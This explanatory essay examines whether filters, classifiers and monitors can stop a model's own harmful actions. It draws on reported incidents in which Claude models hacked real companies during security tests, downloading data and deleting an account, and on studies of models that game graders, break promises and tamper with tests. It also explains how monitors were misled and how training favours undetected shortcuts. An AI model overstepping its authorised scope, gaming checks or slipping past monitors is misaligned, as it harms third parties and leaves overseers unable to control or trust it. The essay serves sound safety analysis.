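A model's refusals don't protect against the model itself, and this matters most where refusals are strong. OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5% of the company's cyber jailbreak tests. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful outputs, however they were produced. Of 1,000 attempts by outsiders, 85 would get past the refusals and about one of those would get past the filter. Of 1,000 attempts by the model itself, which would face only the filter, about ten would get through. The difference is smaller where the filter was already the main defense, as in the AI Security Institute's attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

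A model can learn about filters in general from published research in its training data, but it is less likely to learn the details of its own filter. Anthropic's activation probes, for example, have to be retrained for each model, so a finished probe can't appear in the original training data of the model it guards. Outside attackers also start without these details, but they can experiment.

A popular model has many chances to cause harm because it takes part in so many conversations. Suppose it produces something harmful unprompted once in a million conversations, and the filter misses 1% of these outputs. In a billion conversations, the model would produce 1,000 harmful outputs, and about ten would get through. On average, the filter would block 99 before it missed one. A company that investigated those blocks would find harmful answers to harmless requests from unrelated customers, and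 would probably discover the problem before the first miss. This works only if the misses are random. If the model always produced the same kind of harmful output and the filter always missed that kind, the company would see no blocks.

Outside attackers can also use the result of each attempt to improve the next, as the institute's automated attack did. A deployed model usually starts each conversation with no record of the others, so it could make many attempts across a billion conversations without learning from any of them. Long tasks are an exception, because an agent that works for hours can remember which of its actions a filter blocked. Stored memory, or files that several agents share, could carry the same information between tasks.

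How much a model learns from a block depends on the system. When Fable's output filter stops an answer, the response ends. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a classifier checks each proposed action before it runs. If the classifier denies the action, the agent sees the reason and can try something else. This helps an agent that has made an honest mistake, but it is also the kind of feedback that helps outside attackers.

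An outside attacker who loses an account can open another, but a model has no equivalent option, because all its copies share the same weights and the developer can change or withdraw every copy together. That may not deter a model that disregards its own future, but it lets the developer correct the fault everywhere at once.

The biggest difference for a filter is probably the form the harm takes. Anthropic's weapons classifiers look for text that would help someone make a weapon, which is dangerous whoever reads it. An agent can do harm through an action that is routine in other circumstances, such as deleting a user's account. Whether the deletion is harmful depends on who owns the system and what they have authorised, and the command may not show either.

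### Four break-ins during security tests

Claude models have caused this kind of harm. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In August it found a fourth incident in records that its original review had missed, and in September it published an assessment of all four.

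Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. One outside partner built all the exercises. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

| Model | What it did | How the session ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and used credentials leaked by one machine that installed it to enter a security company's database | It timed out |
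| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted an account | The model lost access |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated systems after its practice target shut down | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after accidentally disabling its target | The model used up its token budget |

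In July, Anthropic suggested that Claude attacked real systems because it took them for part of a simulation. The September assessment withdrew that explanation, at least in its simple form. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions came with written reasoning in which it clearly judged the systems to be real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

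The other fault it identified was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed without checking that the company was part of the exercise. The early version of Opus 4.6 behaved somewhat better. It tried to abandon its task once the target was out of reach, but another configuration error prevented it from doing so, and it tried seven more times before the session ended.

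None of the four models tried to hide what it had done, and Anthropic found no sign of coordination between copies or of goals beyond the assigned task. However, when researchers paused Mythos 5's session at many points and asked whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its ordinary answers and in 27% of the answers they described as private notes that the operators would not read. This is a difference in what the model reported when questioned, and doesn't show that it tried to avoid detection during the incident.

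### What the incidents can show about filters

Anthropic had switched off its cyber filters in all four incidents, so none of them was a filter failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says this was intentional because the filters would have interfered with a test of hacking ability. The filters were also off in an incident that the AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. These cases show that a model can do serious harm that nobody requested, but none of the models had a filter to overcome.

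Anthropic later ran its production classifiers on the records of the three incidents it had studied closely. The classifiers for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 all triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, which would have ended every session almost at once. This result is less informative than it looks, because the classifiers were probably reacting to the instructions, which described an offensive hacking exercise, and would have stopped an authorised test just as quickly.

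A second check left out the instructions and scored only the models' actions. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each record, and a single flag is enough to end a session. If the flags were independent, the chance of getting through even ten turns would be at most 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, and the sessions ran to more than 1,300 actions.

Many of the flagged turns came before the model had reached the public internet, while it was still following its instructions. So the classifiers detected hacking but couldn't distinguish whether it was authorised. That is good enough for a product whose users shouldn't be hacking anyone, but not for a developer who needs to let a model attack a practice target and stop it from attacking a real one.

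The records also have the weakness of any fixed list of attacks. The models produced them with no filter present, so they don't show what the models would have done after a block. Anthropic made a limited attempt to find out with Claude Code's auto-mode classifier, by letting copies of each model continue from the point where the classifier would have stepped in. It also tested an offline monitor, a language model that reviews records after the event:

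| Record | Actions auto mode would have denied | Result of the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the incident |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about half the actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught the incident, probably only because the model described the harm |

Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a block. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Its changes were simple, and Anthropic expects auto mode would have stopped it in most cases, though there were too few tests to give a rate. An outside attacker also retries after a block, but Mythos 5 seems to have done so out of persistence with the task.

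Auto mode did badly on the internal research model's record. Anthropic suggests the session looked much like a normal exercise, which the classifier was instructed to allow.

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident for a different reason: it treated the model's repeated descriptions of its surroundings as simulated as true. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half the actions. The model's error had passed to the monitor through that reasoning, so both layers failed together. Anthropic found no evidence that the model wrote its reasoning to mislead anyone. An outside attacker would have had to work out how to influence the monitor, while the model did so as a by-product of its own mistake.

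Anthropic's newer blocking monitors, built to detect escapes from test environments, reliably caught the behaviour in all these records. Anthropic designed them after learning of the incidents, so this result is about as informative as testing Fable's new classifier on the jailbreak it was trained to stop.

### Whether constitutional classifiers could be adapted

Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could adapt constitutional classifiers to the threat of misaligned models. In principle, a developer could add harmful actions to the constitution's forbidden list and generate new training examples. Their experiments covered only weapons information and attackers outside the model, so they did not test this suggestion.

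Anthropic's review of the incidents, the closest evidence, gives the idea some support. Its cyber classifiers are meant to stop people from misusing Claude, but they also flagged actions a model had taken on its own initiative. A dangerous act can look the same to a filter whether or not a user asked for it.

The idea is harder to apply to acts that are dangerous only in context. A constitution could easily forbid publishing malicious software. It could also forbid attacking a company without permission, but to enforce that rule, a classifier would need to know which companies had given permission. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model knew its practice target and its victim by the same name. A list of permitted systems would have distinguished them better than any classifier, but none of the instructions in the four incidents included one.

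### What a developer can do to a model

A developer controls what its model can see and reach, which gives it large advantages that it doesn't have over an outsider. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. This kind of protection doesn't depend on recognising harmful text.

A developer can also replay a session as often as it likes and change one detail at a time. The internal research model appeared to behave responsibly when it recognised a real company and stopped. But when Anthropic restarted the session from that moment many times, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, the rate fell to zero.

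If the model had a 5.5% chance of stopping in each later stretch of ten actions, independent of the others, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, but without the replays it would have had only a single record, which was reassuring.

In other replays, researchers tested whether Mythos 5 would stop if reminded that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when it had taken three more turns since then. In a separate test, researchers told the internal research model that it could abandon an impossible task without penalty, and it always gave up within four turns of losing its target. Some of the harm might therefore have been avoidable without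 a better filter.

A third advantage for the defender is access to the model's internal activations. Probes already use these to guard against outsiders. Anthropic also used a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. It examined 234 actions for which Mythos 5 had described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning, and for 44 of them the tool's descriptions suggested that the surroundings were real. The tool sometimes invents things, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. If such methods become more reliable, they could reveal differences between what a model writes and what it represents internally, a comparison no company can make for a human attacker.

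Finally, a developer can retrain the model. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 31% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic couldn't find a single cause of the original behaviour, but more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test.

These results may not reflect how a model would behave on a real system, because it may recognise a simulation. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning described the environment as fake, which it was. Their behaviour on a real system could be better than the test suggests, or worse if a model behaves well in other tests because it has recognised them too.

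### How training can work against a check

Retraining also carries a risk. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts automatically and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. If the score depends partly on passing a filter, training favours whatever passes, including both good behaviour and harmful behaviour that the filter misses.

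*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes the simplest form of this process, in which a training loop runs many copies of a model, keeps those whose actions earn a reward and drops the rest. Selection depends only on how often each action earns a reward in each situation. If an automatic scorer checks only whether a copy completed its task, it rewards completion even when a person would have wanted the copy to stop.

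A worked example shows what happens when a filter is part of the score. Suppose a model works honestly in 90% of its attempts and takes a harmful shortcut in the rest. Honest work completes the task 40% of the time, and a shortcut completes it 80% of the time. A filter catches nine in ten of the common shortcuts but always misses one rare kind. Each round of training keeps the attempts that completed the task without a flag, and the next round has the same mix as those attempts:

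| Rounds of training | Honest work | Shortcuts the filter usually catches | Shortcuts the filter misses | Attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 96.6% | under 0.01% | 3.4% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 46.8% | practically none | 53.2% | practically none |

The undetected shortcut doubles relative to honest work in every round, and by the tenth it accounts for more than half of all attempts, even though the model hasn't planned anything or learned that a filter exists. After five rounds, honest work has also become more common and the filter flags almost nothing, so a developer watching the flags would conclude that training had worked.

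This outcome depends on the shortcut succeeding more often than honest work. If both completed the task equally often, the undetected shortcut would stay at about 0.1%, and the filter would have removed nearly all the harm. Penalising flagged outputs is therefore most dangerous on tasks that are hard or impossible to do honestly. The internal research model and the early Opus 4.6 both faced such tasks once their targets had disappeared.

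Real training changes a model in smaller steps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for one common method, in which the model makes several attempts at a task and training compares their scores:

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here Δθ is the change in a behaviour's weight (on a logarithmic scale) after one batch of attempts, π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and Ā is how far their scores exceed the group average. The constant κη depends on the training set-up. For the same Ā, the weight of a behaviour that appears in one attempt in 1,000 changes only 1/500 as much as it would if the behaviour appeared in half of them, and the weight of a behaviour that never appears doesn't change.

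A human attacker can think of an approach and try it on purpose, whereas training can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning, combined with its advantage under the reward, predicted how it later changed better than frequency alone. A developer could use the same two numbers to look for likely bypasses before training, provided it has some way to recognise the behaviour that its filter misses.

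A model in training, however, can make far more attempts than any outsider. The institute's attack on Claude's filters took 660,000 queries. When Anthropic searched for further incidents, it scanned about 481 million records, including many from reinforcement learning. A model in training also retains the effects of earlier attempts, unlike a deployed model, because each adjustment to its weights carries over to every later attempt.

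A filter that isn't used to train the model or choose which version to release doesn't create this pressure directly. It is also a fairer test of the finished model, just as an exam works better when the students haven't seen the questions. But keeping the filter separate means the developer gives up an easy signal for teaching the model to behave. The separation may also be incomplete, because a different filter trained on the same examples could have the same blind spots.

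Flawed scoring in training can affect a model's behaviour well beyond the original tasks. Anthropic built a simulation in which a model could solve an exercise only by attacking an outside company's service. None of eight ordinary Claude models attacked the service, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flawed scoring did in 38% of runs.

### A test of whether models follow their graders

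A model that has learned to satisfy a check might have picked up particular habits that score well, or it might adjust its behaviour to whatever it expects the check to reward. The second is more worrying for a filter, because the model could change its behaviour as soon as it expected a different check.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to measure reward-seeking in their paper *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it expects its grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs, to reward. This is difficult to measure because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

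The team separated them by giving copies of a model opposite information. It trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals in which the grader prefers one style of programming and users prefer another. A second copy learned from documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an AI had behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. If both copies then follow their own version of the grader's taste, the difference between them measures reward-seeking:

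gap = log-odds(rate when the grader wants the behaviour and the other party doesn't) − log-odds(rate when the preferences are reversed)

The log-odds of a rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model favours the grader. Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of an open model, which they had trained to please the grader, users and the company's leadership respectively. The method identified the right party in most tests, but the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests.

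They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and the company's leadership, changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to the grader in particular.

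The most striking test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed the roles. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise, with the gap worked out from those rates:

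| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before it learned from any documents, the late version already broke its promise about as often as the 87% in the table, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. Information that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

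Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to tamper with the tests. On one style choice, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5.

None of these models faced a filter, so the study doesn't show that a model would try to get past one. But a model like the late version of o3 might behave well wherever it expects a check and badly elsewhere. A filter that covers the same subjects as the checks would then have little to block, and a developer shouldn't take its low flag rate as evidence that the model behaves well on other subjects.

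The evidence is also narrow. It comes from one training run without the safety training that released models receive, and mostly from short programming tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but didn't find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too different from o3's to produce it. But Højmark and colleagues, who needed many revisions to get their documents to work, had warned that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the set-up was poor.

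### Predicting which behaviours spread

If the effect is real in some models and absent in others, developers need to know what produces it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Researchers can use it to test explanations that they have mostly argued about in words. The team checked the framework against real training runs.

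It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. For example, if a developer spreads 10,000 attempts evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward in at most 100 attempts, while working out what the grader checks could help in all 10,000.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier and simpler mathematical model, led to the same hypothesis. In it, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency requires multiplying the variety of training by a roughly constant factor. That factor comes from a toy model and could be very different for a commercial system.

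Varied training usually corrects narrow bad habits, because a trick that works in one setting fails in the next. If the prediction is right, it could also make a model more sensitive to checks in general, even if the developer never includes the filter in that training.

Anthropic's training records, however, show no steady rise in episodes where a model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then broke it. For Mythos 5, the rate fell from 3.4% early in reinforcement learning to 2.0% late, and for Opus 5 it was 2.7% at both stages. In about 42% of the episodes flagged for Mythos 5, the model had reasoned that the tests wouldn't check what it was doing. The count relies on another AI system to judge the model's written reasoning, so it leaves out any episode in which the model acted the same way without writing its reasoning down.
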